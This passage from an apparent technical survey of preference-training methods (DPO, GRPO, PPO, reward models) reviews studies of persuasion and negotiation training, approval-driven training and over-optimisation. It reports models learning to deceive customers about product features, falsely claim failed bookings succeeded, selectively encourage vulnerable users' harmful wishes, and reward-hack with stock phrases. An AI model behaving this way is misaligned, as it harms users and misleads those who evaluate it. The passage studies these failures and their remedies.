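A message that moves the listener from −0.6 to −0.2 earns 0.2. Over a conversation, these rewards add up to half the total change in B, so the persuader can't earn more by prolonging the conversation. Another reward depends on the listener's final decision, from +3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection, and a judge model adjusts it for the quality of the strategy. The weight λ sets how much the turn rewards count relative to the outcome reward.

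The researchers used an adapted form of GRPO to train a persuader with only 4 billion parameters on 1,800 scenarios, and tested it on 120 others.

| Persuader | Full acceptance |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, without this training | 25.8% |
| GRPO, final decision only | 24.2% |
| GRPO, final decision and strategy score | 35.8% |
| Turn rewards only | 19.2% |
| PROBE-RPO, λ = 0.5 | 52.5% |
| PROBE-RPO, λ = 1 | 30.0% |

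The turn rewards help partly because GRPO compared only four conversations per scenario. When all four ended the same way, the outcome didn't show which was better, but the beliefs usually still differed. However, a persuader trained only on beliefs learned to make listeners receptive without getting them to commit, and 37.5% of its conversations ended in conditional acceptance. Each value of λ was tested in only one training run, so the best value is uncertain.

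The trained persuader asked an open question about the listener's concerns in about 80% of its first messages, and moved on to concrete plans and requests for a decision later. Such questions rarely win immediate agreement, so comparisons of single messages can undervalue them.

The policy also worked on listeners not used in training. On a subset of the scenarios, it won full acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna in 75% of conversations and from Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45%. All the listeners were language models, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the results transfer to people. They did not include DPO among their baselines, although changes in belief could also be used to label preference pairs for DPO.

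### GRPO in negotiation

Other recent work relies on the final outcome alone. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina et al., 2026) had Qwen3-14B negotiate with a frozen copy of itself over moral and practical dilemmas. The two copies had opposing aims, such as protecting a patient's confidentiality and getting an innocent person out of jail. A judge model scored the final proposal from 0 to 5, and a negotiation that reached no agreement within seven rounds scored 0. GRPO then used this one score to train the unfrozen copy on all the messages it had written.

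This coarse signal was enough to change behaviour. The agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97% during training, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. With random sampling, another judge preferred the trained model's handling of the conflict to the original model's in 63.0% of decided comparisons. A model trained with the same kind of value score but without negotiation won only 41.8%. Anantaprayoon and colleagues warn that faster agreement may be premature compromise, that a single score gives little information about individual moves, and that self-play may limit the variety of strategies.

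Bergemann and colleagues show that the results of training depend heavily on what the reward contains. They fine-tuned models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on simulated bargaining, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but lowered their deal rate. GRPO against a fixed opponent then raised the deal rate again but lost part of the gains. They trace this to a reward that did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad price, a flaw that more exploration would not correct.

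Reinforcement learning can produce strong bargainers when the reward captures the economic result. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a model with 30 billion parameters progressed from naive bargaining to sophisticated persuasion over four phases of training. It earned more than twice the surplus of much larger general models, including GPT-5.4, and held up against stronger and hostile counterparts it had not trained with. The larger models had no special training in bargaining, so this comparison does not show how well the same model could have bargained after training with DPO.

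### When approval rewards manipulation

Anyone can check a price, but many assistants learn instead from the approval of the person they are talking to, which they can influence without helping that person.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this in a simulated shop where a customer could learn about the products only from a chatbot. A judge model played the customer and chose the better conversation in each pair. Under immediate feedback, it chose before learning whether the purchase met its needs. Under hindsight feedback, it chose after the researchers had simulated the purchase and told it the result. They trained Llama-2-7B on each kind of feedback with both DPO and PPO.

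They then measured satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1, and true utility. Utility was −1 if the customer bought something that lacked a required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Algorithm | Feedback in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| PPO | immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
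| DPO | hindsight | 0.35 | +0.18 |
| PPO | hindsight | 0.41 | +0.18 |

With immediate feedback, both PPO and DPO produced chatbots that pleased customers but harmed them, for example by claiming that a television had a resolution it lacked. With hindsight feedback, both produced useful chatbots. Whether training helped or harmed customers therefore depended on the objective, though the algorithm affected how much. PPO did significantly more harm than DPO when both learned from immediate feedback, as one would expect if PPO optimises the same flawed reward more effectively.

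Liang and colleagues confirmed the effect with 200 people, using two DPO chatbots, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback. Right after the conversation, participants rated the two nearly the same, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they knew whether the product met their requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. Of the buyers who had dealt with the immediate-feedback chatbot, 64% regretted the purchase, compared with 23% for the hindsight chatbot.

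Models can also learn to manipulate only some users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. It used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single rated answers instead of pairs, and repeated the training on new conversations. A booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. In conversations that resembled therapy, the model learned to recognise users who rewarded harmful encouragement, even when they were only 2% of all users. It encouraged those users' destructive wishes and gave everyone else appropriate advice, so an average over all users would hardly reveal the problem.

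Williams and colleagues expect such behaviour with any effective training method, because the feedback causes it. They saw similar results in preliminary tests with a variant of expert iteration, which is neither DPO nor PPO. Changing the training data helped only partly. The harmful behaviour fell little even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data. When another model filtered out bad conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings but began discouraging users from booking at all.

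Waiting for the user's later approval does not fully solve the problem either. In another of these environments, simulated users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asked for advice, acted on it and then rated the next exchange. They enjoyed the experience at first, so the model learned to leave out the risks and steer them towards it. Hindsight worked in the simulated shop because the customer soon found out whether the television had the right features, whereas the harm from smoking appears years after the rating.

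## What a reward model is used for besides reinforcement learning

DPO needs only pairs of responses in which the better one is labeled. In most of the dialogue experiments with DPO, a model rather than a person labeled the pairs.

Lambert asked in late 2023 what developers give up when they drop the separate reward model. Three of the open questions in Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, a post in his newsletter, bear on this:

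- Does RLHF owe some of its stability and scale to training the reward model separately from the policy? Leading laboratories did this, and DPO as published does not allow it.
- Can developers turn other scores, such as results of code tests or toxicity ratings, into useful pairs for DPO? If not, Lambert wrote, they would always need reinforcement learning as an alternative.
- What replaces the feedback that reinforcement learning gets by scoring fresh responses?

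He also wondered whether DPO would do especially well with labels from a language model. He put GPT-4's accuracy on general chat and reasoning comparisons at 80% and people's at about 70%.

### Labelling pairs during training

In online DPO, a reward model can pick the best and worst of the fresh responses to form each new pair. These labels are synthetic because no person compares the responses.

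In 2024, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that everyone was recommending variants of online DPO, but that this had not led to meaningfully better models. Developers of released models have since adopted it. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes one round of offline DPO followed by two rounds of online DPO. *Voxtral* (2025), on Mistral's speech-input models, and *Ministral 3* (2026), on another Mistral model family, also report using online DPO. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on real users' conversations instead of preference pairs, and tests it by using it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO.

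| Source | Responses per prompt | What ranks them |
|---|---|---|
| *Yi-Lightning Technical Report*, online rounds | 16 | reward model |
| *Voxtral*, online DPO | 2 | text reward model that reads a transcript of the audio |
| *Ministral 3* | 2 | reward model that compares two responses, plus a rule against endless loops |
| *WildReward*, offline DPO | 4 | reward model trained on user conversations |
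| *WildReward*, online DPO | 8 | the same reward model |

All of these pipelines use both DPO and a reward model. Choosing the best and worst from more responses makes the labels more reliable, because a reward model is less likely to misrank a widely separated pair. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of two responses are 1.1 standard deviations apart on average, and the best and worst of 16 are 3.5 apart. However, generating 16 responses takes eight times as much computation as generating two.

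*Voxtral* reports that online DPO improved responses more than offline DPO did. *Ministral 3* makes the same claim but gives no figures for the comparison. Lanchantin and colleagues' controlled experiments are therefore better evidence that fresh responses help. In *WildReward*, online DPO clearly improved the starting model, and the gain was larger with the paper's new reward model than with ArmoRM, which REFUEL's developers used.

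A separately trained reward model is also useful without PPO, because developers can reuse it with different policies and algorithms. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses one reward model to build offline DPO pairs and to score outputs for GRPO. In the Voxtral pipeline, the reward model receives only a transcription of the audio given to the policy. According to *Voxtral*, the transcription is enough to judge meaning, style and factual coherence, though a reward model without the audio presumably can't detect when the policy misinterprets a speaker's tone.

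### Turning scores into preferences

Any procedure that scores responses can in principle produce pairs for DPO, including the code tests Lambert asked about, but results vary in practice. An automatic answer checker worked well in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, but in Xu and colleagues' experiments, iterative DPO with code tests left the model well below its starting score on competition problems. Rules can also override a reward model. In *Ministral 3*, any response that falls into an endless loop loses its pair, whatever score the reward model gives it. Such loops appear only when the model generates text during training, which *Ministral 3* gives as one reason online DPO is important.

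Reducing two scores to a winner and a loser discards the size of the gap between them. In *Why reward models are key for alignment*, an early 2024 post on Interconnects, Lambert objects that DPO treats each response in a pair as entirely good or entirely bad, while a numerical reward has gradations.

*Ministral 3* recovers some of this information by using the reward model's probability p that response A is better than response B. The loss weights both possible labels, which we can write as

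−p · log σ(g) − (1 − p) · log σ(−g)

where g is the implicit reward of A minus that of B. It is lowest when σ(g) = p. If p is 0.88, training aims for a gap of 2, and if p is 0.55, for a gap of 0.2. With an ordinary label, the gap would grow without limit in both cases, as it does for any pair with one-sided labels.

The probabilities have to be accurate for this to work. If people prefer A 88% of the time but the reward model gives 99%, the training target becomes a gap of 4.6 instead of 2. The developers therefore adjust the reward model's temperature to calibrate its probabilities.

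They also apply online DPO to their reasoning models after GRPO, because these models solved hard problems better but were worse at ordinary conversation. The reward model scores only the final answer, without the reasoning that precedes it. Online DPO substantially raised chat benchmark scores for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. The 3-billion-parameter model hardly improved on public benchmarks, though it did better in the company's own human evaluations.

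### Choosing the best of several samples

A reward model can improve answers without changing the policy. In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, used this as a baseline. They put the KL divergence between the selected responses and the original policy at

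log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 3.2 for n = 64 and 3.9 for n = 128. Doubling n adds at most 0.7, so selection changes behaviour slowly. A divergence of 10 would require about 60,000 responses to every prompt. To match the divergence of their trained policies at β = 0.5, Zhou and colleagues needed 64 responses. At β = 0.1 the required number was impractically large, and they stopped at 128.

Training requires the extra computation once, instead of every time the model is used. For example, a single answer from the DPO dialogue model of Rafailov and colleagues could compete with the best of 128 sampled answers.

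Picking the highest-scoring response also favours responses that the reward model overrates. If each score is the sum of the response's true quality and an independent error with the same distribution, then on average half the gain in score from picking the top response is error. The reward model that picks the responses should therefore not also grade them. On a task with long answers, Zhou and colleagues had only one set of reward models for both purposes. Best-of-n scored far above the trained policies, and they left it out of the main comparison as unfair.

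### Selecting and checking data

Developers can use the same scores to choose which pairs to train on, as was done for UltraMix. They can also filter pairs using a DPO model's implicit reward. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) measures a pair's difficulty by the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards.

Elaborate rules for choosing which new response pairs to label do not always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) varied only the judge and the selection rule in online DPO, keeping the prompts, starting policy and labelling budget fixed, and random selection was a strong competitor.

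Lambert's *Why reward models are key for alignment* also proposes using reward models to examine what models learn from a preference dataset. A researcher can write two texts that differ in one respect, such as the viewpoint they express, and check which one scores higher. This requires no prompting or long generated answers. Scoring texts can also expose a poor reward model. Lambert scored a sentence word by word with a public reward model, which gave "I love to" 2.2, "I love to walk" −0.4 and "I love to walk the dog" 2.3. Scores for unfinished texts can be so erratic that developers who use PPO often give less weight to responses that were cut off.

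### Combining several signals

A good response usually has to meet several standards at once. With separate scores for each, a developer can add them up with chosen weights:

R = w₁ · helpfulness + w₂ · safety − w₃ · length − w₄ · broken rules

Suppose response A scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while B scores 1 and 1.5. With equal weights, A wins by 3 to 2.5. If the developer doubles the weight on safety, B wins by 4 to 3, without anyone collecting a new label. The change takes effect immediately with best-of-n selection, while with DPO or reinforcement learning the developer has to relabel the responses and train again. REPO's mixture of a reward model, a judge and fixed rules is a more elaborate version of the same idea.

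A plain human label lacks this flexibility because the rater has already weighed the qualities against each other. Zhou and colleagues therefore asked whether DPO could handle several objectives when raters compare responses on each one separately. Their method, Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO), first trains a reward model r₁ for one objective, such as harmlessness. It then trains the policy on preference pairs for a second objective, such as helpfulness, whose reward is r₂.

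If helpfulness has weight w, the combined reward is (1 − w) · r₁ + w · r₂. The policy that is optimal for this reward has an implicit reward r̂ equal to it, apart from a constant for each prompt. Solving for r₂ gives

r₂ = ( r̂ − (1 − w) · r₁ ) / w + constant

Putting this into the Bradley-Terry model removes the constant, as in the original proof, and yields a loss for one pair:

−log σ( [ Δr̂ − (1 − w) · Δr₁ ] / w )

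Here Δ means the value for the more helpful response minus the value for the other. At w = 1 this is ordinary DPO. Suppose w is 0.5, raters find A more helpful than B 73% of the time, and the harmlessness model scores A 3 points lower. The average loss is then lowest at Δr̂ = 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−3) = −1, so the policy learns to favour B although raters usually find A more helpful.

Zhou and colleagues prove that MODPO has the same optimum as RLHF with the combined reward. In a test with simulated raters, MODPO balanced helpfulness and harmlessness at least as well as RLHF did. RLHF was slightly better on harmlessness alone, perhaps because refusing to answer is an easy way to be harmless. Training one policy took 4.0 GPU-hours with MODPO and 13.8 with RLHF. On the long-answer task, it took 9.4 and 34.0. The evaluation used reward models and GPT models instead of people, and did not cover multi-turn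 dialogue.

MODPO still needs a reward model for every objective but one, and a new training run for each choice of weights on the objectives. Zhou and colleagues also tried a variant that needs neither, in which they trained one DPO policy per objective and averaged the two policies' parameters, so changing the weights took no further training. This variant did consistently worse than MODPO.

### Judges, implicit rewards and automatic checks

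Many developers now use a general language model as the judge. In one stage of reinforcement learning for *Ministral 3*, a judge model checks each response against a list of short criteria written for the prompt, and the reward is the fraction of criteria the response meets. Developers can change the criteria without training a new reward model. But such a list rewards only what its writers thought to include, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* argues. The paper cites a finding that psychiatrists agree poorly when they rate model responses with a shared list of criteria, even after calibration. A reward model trained on people's choices can pick up qualities that those people find hard to put into words.

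The distinction between judges and reward models is also becoming less clear. *Ministral 3* uses a reward model fine-tuned to predict which of two responses people prefer. In 2024, Lambert expected judges that generate text to eventually be at least as good as models that output only a score.

A developer who already has a DPO model can use the policy's implicit reward instead of training a separate reward model. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) uses it to align models across languages. However, the implicit reward is usually less accurate than an explicit one on unfamiliar responses.

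Automatic checks are the hardest to exploit, but they apply only where a program can verify the answer. Lanchantin and colleagues tested whether training with an answer checker carries over to tasks suited to a reward model, and vice versa. They ran online DPO on mathematics problems with a checker, on everyday user requests with a reward model, and on both in different orders.

| Training signal | Math500, % correct | Arena-Hard, score |
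|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.8 |
| Checker only | 58.7 | 34.9 |
| Reward model only | 35.0 | 50.4 |
| Checker first, then reward model | 33.3 | 61.2 |
| Reward model first, then checker | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 57.1 |

Training with the checker alone improved open-ended answers a little, perhaps because some Arena-Hard prompts involve mathematics or code. Ending training with the reward model erased all the gains in mathematics, while ending with the checker kept most of the gains from both. The combined runs could last up to ten times as long as the run with the reward model alone, so part of their lead on Arena-Hard may come from longer training.

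### How policies exploit a reward model

All these uses depend on a score that stands in for quality, and training can raise the score without improving the response. This is called reward hacking or over-optimisation. In October 2026, researchers at the health company Sword Health and their colleagues measured its extent in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with a variant of GRPO on two tasks, writing a counsellor's next reply to a patient and writing short stories. The reward models were trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists and story readers. Separate benchmarks measured quality, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench for stories.

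In both tasks the reward model's score kept rising, while the benchmark score rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the model's private reasoning, which the reward model did not score. The share of reasoning texts naming the Reddit forum that supplied the story prompts grew from 1% to 59%.

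The researchers' remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties while training is under way:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model examines 32 recent responses with their reward scores. It looks for undesirable habits in the responses that scored above average for their prompt.
2. If it finds a new habit in responses to at least two prompts, it writes a short description, which becomes a penalty.
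3. A smaller judge model checks every later response against the active penalties, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5.
4. A penalty lapses when none of the sampled responses triggers it any longer.

The reward model still supplies the main reward. The table shows benchmark scores at the best checkpoint and averaged over the last quarter of training.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, end | Stories, best | Stories, end |
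|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The penalties raised the peak score and prevented most of the decline, so stopping the ordinary run early would not have done as well. The language model that proposed the penalties, GLM 5.2, also judged the counselling benchmark, which is a reason for caution. However, a different judge, Kimi-K3, gave the same ranking, with final averages of 4.05 with penalties and 3.59 without.

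The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained on whole conversations, using a simulated patient and up to four replies by the policy. Without penalties, the benchmark score rose and then declined as the reward continued to grow, but it stayed high with penalties. Training on whole conversations might have removed the problem, because a reward model given the earlier replies could assign a lower score to the fifth "Okay" in a row. However, the reward model still scored each reply separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether one that scores only the finished transcript would be harder to exploit.

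Better training data did not solve the problem either. The researchers built about 15,000 new pairs, in which the preferred response was high-scoring and free of known tricks and the rejected response used at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on held-out preferences was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% before. The policy exploited the new model too, mostly with different tricks. Accuracy on a fixed test set is evidently a poor predictor of how well a reward model resists exploitation when a policy is trained against it.

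The study did not use DPO, but switching to online DPO would not remove the incentive, because online DPO also learns to produce whatever the reward model ranks highest. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, for example, the reward model ranked long answers highest, and online DPO learned to produce them.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov and others reported in 2024 that DPO also over-optimises, although it has no explicit reward model to exploit. It over-optimises the implicit reward, as training keeps widening the gaps between the responses in the dataset after this has stopped making new responses better. In a later example, the summarisation model of Pipano and colleagues got worse with further passes through the data.

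*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO and its relatives as more susceptible to over-optimisation than RLHF, because the policy drifts away from the reference policy during training. The paper corrects for this drift with importance sampling, which reweights examples from one distribution so that their average approximates the average under another. A few rare examples can have very large weights, so the method caps the weights. The paper reports that the method reduces over-optimisation, particularly when β is small and the ordinary penalty is weak.

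*Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a DPO model answering a simple question at great length, with meaningless repetition. The paper attributes this to DPO making neurons more alike than supervised fine-tuning does, which makes the network's internal representations redundant. It proposes constraining the network's weights as well as its outputs.

Both remedies restrain the policy without evaluating its new responses. Mahadik found that the DPO loss is an unreliable guide to when to stop training, so a developer who trains offline still needs an outside measure of quality. One way to choose a checkpoint is to score fresh responses from each one with a reward model, as Lanchantin and colleagues did with 470 held-out prompts.
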